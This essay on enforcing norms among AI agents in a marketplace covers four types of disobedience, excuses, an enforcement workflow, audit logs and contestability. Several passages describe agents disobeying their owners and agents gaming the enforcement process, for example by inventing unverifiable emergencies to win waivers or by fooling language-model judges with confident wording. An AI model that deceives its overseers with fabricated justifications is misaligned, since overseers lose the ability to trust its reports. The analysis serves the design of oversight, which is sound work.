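Once the marketplace knows that the seller broke N1 and the buyer broke N2, it still has to decide how to respond. In their paper on disobedience, Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting violations is not enough, because agents sometimes break a norm on purpose and for good reason. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) likewise argues that autonomous agents should respect norms but deviate from them when blind compliance may lead to worse outcomes.

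A monitor that considers only the act cannot take into account a good reason for breaking a norm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents can report each other, and a report may lead to a ban. The judge is prompted to consider only the norms and the agent's recent actions, without assumptions about the wider context. Such a judge would treat a taxi speeding to a hospital like any other speeding taxi, unless the passenger's heart attack appeared in the list of actions.

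### Four types of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and divide it into four types. In their first example, a driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h limit on an empty road to arrive sooner. This is direct disobedience, and the taxi prefers that the violation go undetected. If it speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, the violation is a justified exception, and the taxi expects the institution to cancel the fine.

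Civil disobedience is meant to change the norm. For example, a social media platform bans images of female nipples as explicit content. Activists post them openly and accept being banned, because they want the platform to allow images of breastfeeding and videos about breast self-examination. Trolling breaks a norm without trying to change it, as when a driverless car breaks every speed limit because its owner wants to show everyone that they can afford to ignore the law.

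| | Direct disobedience | Justified exception | Civil disobedience | Trolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants others to notice | No | Indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Attitude to the sanction | Wants to avoid it | Expects a waiver | Accepts it | Wants it |
| Argument | No justification | Justification | Explanation of why the norm should change | None |
| Response | Sanction, and an audit of the monitoring | Waiver | Sanction, and a signal that the norm may need reform | Sanction, with no signal for reform |

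### Explanations, justifications and excuses

An explanation clarifies how a violation came about. A justification gives reasons not to sanction the agent, and an excuse is a claim that complying was outside the agent's control. In another of the paper's examples, a house robot with a low battery ignores its owner's request for a third beer and goes to charge, since the owner may be too drunk to notice. This is direct disobedience, but the robot would have had an excuse if its battery had been empty.

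An excuse does not make an act right. *The Grounds of Excuses* (Van Loon, 2023) quotes several philosophers on this point, including one who describes an excused agent as having acted wrongly but deserving less blame or none. A justification, by contrast, must show both why the agent made its decision and why another decision would not have been possible, according to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026).

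*Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks* (Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2009) distinguishes five kinds of excuse. The examples here come from the marketplace.

| Kind of excuse | What the agent claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | It lacked knowledge | The buyer's clock was wrong |
| Power-based | It was unable to comply | The payment system was down |
| Norm-based | Another norm took priority | A fraud rule required the buyer to hold the payment |
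| Counts-as | It interpreted a term differently | The seller thought a chat message counted as approval |
| Social | Others do the same | Most sellers pay first and get approval later |

Boella and colleagues suggest that norm-based excuses preserve other agents' trust better than counts-as excuses do. Slavkovik and colleagues also cite the philosopher Bernard Gert, who has a shorter list of excuses: limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. Their own scheme treats all excuses alike and leaves finer distinctions to future work. This lack of distinction is a problem for norm-based excuses, because the taxi with the patient could also claim that another norm took priority. Whether the taxi can get a waiver depends on whether the institution calls that claim an excuse or a justification.

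### From a violation to a response

The proposed architecture separates the norms from an enforcement policy. The norms define what counts as a violation, and the policy sets the sanctions and the reasons the institution will accept for waiving them. A waiver therefore leaves the violation on record. If the institution often waives sanctions under a norm for the same reason, it can see that the norm may need an explicit exception.

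The institution handles each event in six steps:

1. It opens a case that records the actor, the act, the time, the context, the evidence, the actor's account and any argument the actor offers.
2. It works out which norms apply, resolves conflicts between them, and checks whether the act broke any. If not, it records compliance and stops.
3. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the record. If this changes the context, it repeats step 2.
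4. It checks the actor's argument. It grants a waiver if the actor has offered a justification, the justification passes the check, and the policy permits a waiver for this violation.
5. Otherwise it assigns a type to the violation.
6. It applies the response for that type.

Step 5 checks for each type of violation in a fixed order. A violation is unintentional if the actor's excuse is accepted. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration (being caught on camera does not count), an accepted explanation, an explicit call for reform and a willingness to face the sanction. Trolling requires publicity, no argument, signs such as boasting, and evidence that the actor wants the sanction. Any other violation is direct disobedience.

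This default is harsh because it classes a buyer who forgot to pay but cannot prove it with deliberate offenders, even though the paper defines disobedience as intentional. It also classes a taxi with a real emergency this way if the policy permits no waiver for speeding. An institution that uses the scheme should therefore treat "direct" as "no accepted reason" and not infer intent from it.

Sanctions also work differently on software than on people. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain, notes that agents without memory are hard to deter. Its sanctions range from warnings and limits on how often an agent can act to suspended privileges and bans, so that they contain the damage even if the agent learns nothing. It first quarantines agents with software faults instead of punishing them immediately. Limits and suspensions would also suit trolls,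 because trolls may welcome a fine.

### The late invoice and the unapproved refund

The buyer breaks N2 when step 4 ends without payment, and a clock reports the missed deadline as an event. The response then depends on the buyer's answer.

| What the buyer does | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the payment system rejected two attempts | Unintentional | A milder response, and perhaps a better payment interface |
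| Shows that paying on time would have sent the money to a fraudster, a reason the policy accepts | Justified exception | Waiver |
| Announces that three steps are too few for any buyer and offers to pay the fine | Civil disobedience | Fine, and a review of the deadline |
| Boasts about paying late, gives no reason and asks for a fine | Trolling | Fine |
| Gives no answer | Direct disobedience | Fine, and an audit |

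If the marketplace already has a fraud rule that outranks N2, the second case doesn't need the waiver, because the buyer is judged compliant when the conflict between the norms is resolved in step 2. The designer therefore has to decide which exceptions to put in the norms and which to put in the enforcement policy.

The supervisor's approval at step 4 came too late to undo the seller's violation of N1, though the policy could allow a smaller sanction because of the approval. Suppose the seller argues that the customer needed the money urgently. Under the stricter definition of a justification, the seller must also show that waiting was impossible. The approval came only one step later, which suggests that the seller could have waited, so the marketplace would probably reject the argument and classify the case as direct disobedience.

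If the seller had instead mistaken a chat message for an approval, it could offer a counts-as excuse. Accepting the excuse would mean treating the violation as unintentional, and the marketplace should then state more clearly what counts as an approval.

### Agents that learn which reasons work

Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the scheme, arguing that a toy system in a narrow domain would have revealed no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That is a reasonable defence of the architecture's logic, but conceptual analysis cannot establish whether people would assign the same type to the same case. Testing this would require only written cases and several people to label them independently. Agreement could well be low, since Im's two annotators often disagreed even about whether an agent had complied.

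The scheme also relies on arguments from the accused agent. As a safeguard, the paper validates each argument, which at a minimum must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A false claim that nobody can check can still meet these conditions. For example, a taxi could claim that its passenger was ill, and nothing would contradict it without a record of the passenger's health.

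Suppose 100 sellers each pay a refund without approval, 10 of them in real emergencies. If all 100 claim an emergency and the records disprove half of the 90 false claims, 55 sellers get a waiver but only 10 deserve it. Requiring positive evidence would reduce false waivers, but it would also punish sellers whose real emergencies left no record. If a language model checks the arguments, confident wording may help the liars, as it did with the judges Advani tested.

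The paper's model of agents makes this problem more likely because it assumes that an agent knows how the institution will classify each option and takes the expected sanction into account. In the example of the banned images, the activist compares posting openly with obeying the ban, using weights invented for illustration. Each reason has one weight for the option it supports and another against the alternative. The reasons for posting total 8 and those against it total 3, so posting is acceptable. The reasons against obeying total 5 and those for it total 4, so the activist has to post. An agent that can reason this way can also work out which story would earn a waiver, and the paper has no specific defence against this beyond validation and the limits in the policy.

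An agent gains less by pretending to be a civil disobedient, because the sanction still applies. But a troll can enter the reform process by making a plausible call for reform and offering to accept the sanction. The marketplace could require agents to state their reasons when they act, before anyone accuses them. It could also investigate a random sample of waivers. An agent that plans its story in advance could still pass these checks.

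### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowing fits none of the four types well. An agent that secretly reports its owner's fraud breaks a duty of confidentiality without protesting publicly, so it faces a sanction unless its justification warrants a waiver. Slavkovik and colleagues left this case out because it is specific to privacy.

The follow-up paper *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a separate procedure for reports about an agent's producer. The agent must use an authorised channel and normally start with internal compliance. It can report to an independent auditor or a regulator if the case is urgent or the internal channel fails to act. The institution checks the agent's claim and treats disclosures that fail this check as unauthorised. The paper calls for protection against false reports and gaming but only outlines how this would work.

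### What a monitor must record

Agents should also be able to dispute a verdict. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture implicitly assumes an infallible institution, and they leave appeals to future work. The architecture does store the reasons for changes to a case and records any later change of type, and an appeal could use this information.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things that an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict. For the refund, the marketplace would have to keep the following:

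| What the auditor needs | Record for N1 |
|---|---|
| The action | The refund number, amount, recipient and time |
| Its context | The request, earlier attempts and any approvals |
| A verdict under a stated policy | The version of N1, the counts-as rule for approvals and the facts used |
| The responsible party | The seller, and anyone who ordered or delegated the payment |
| The integrity of the record | Protection against later changes |

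One missing field, such as the approvals for N1, can make a whole class of cases undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues grade log integrity from no protection, through append-only logs and logs with cryptographically linked entries, to signed records that outsiders can verify. In their tests, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

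A record can be intact but incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues approvals had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The missing approval disproves the firm's claim only if the server's log is complete for the relevant period. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log, so the verdict was undecidable. In the marketplace, a missing approval likewise proves a violation of N1 only if the approval log is complete up to step 3. Someone other than the seller should keep that log, and each approval should name the refund it covers.

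The record should also contain enough information to repeat the decision. The design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces a disputed decision to the responsible clause and reproduces the result from the recorded inputs. This is straightforward for N1 and N2. For N3, the marketplace would also have to keep the language model's version, its prompt and its original answer. Even then, a second run might give a different verdict.

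According to *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), an appeal can dispute the input, the method or the result. The seller might say that the timestamp is wrong, that the marketplace applied the wrong norm, or that another seller went unpunished for the same act. The institution then has to justify its verdict, not just explain how the software reached it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a machine-learning decision. The first is incorrect information, such as a wrong timestamp. The second is evidence the system neglected, such as a valid approval by chat. The third is disagreement between equally well-supported models, such as two judges with the same measured accuracy that disagree about the curt reply.

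An agent or person cannot contest a decision without knowing about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed agent systems and found almost no way for outsiders to challenge what an agent had done. Without notice and an identifier for the action, an affected person cannot find the process to contest. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) reports that people subject to automated decisions also want help understanding and contesting them, and want to know who is responsible.

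The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for such notices. An online platform that restricts content must give a statement of reasons with the type of restriction, the grounds and the facts, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Where applicable, the statement must also disclose whether automated means detected the content, according to the text of the act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

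A detailed record can endanger a whistleblower. The procedure in *Whistleblowing and the machine* replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym and keeps the real identity in a protected store that only designated investigators can open. The system logs every access.
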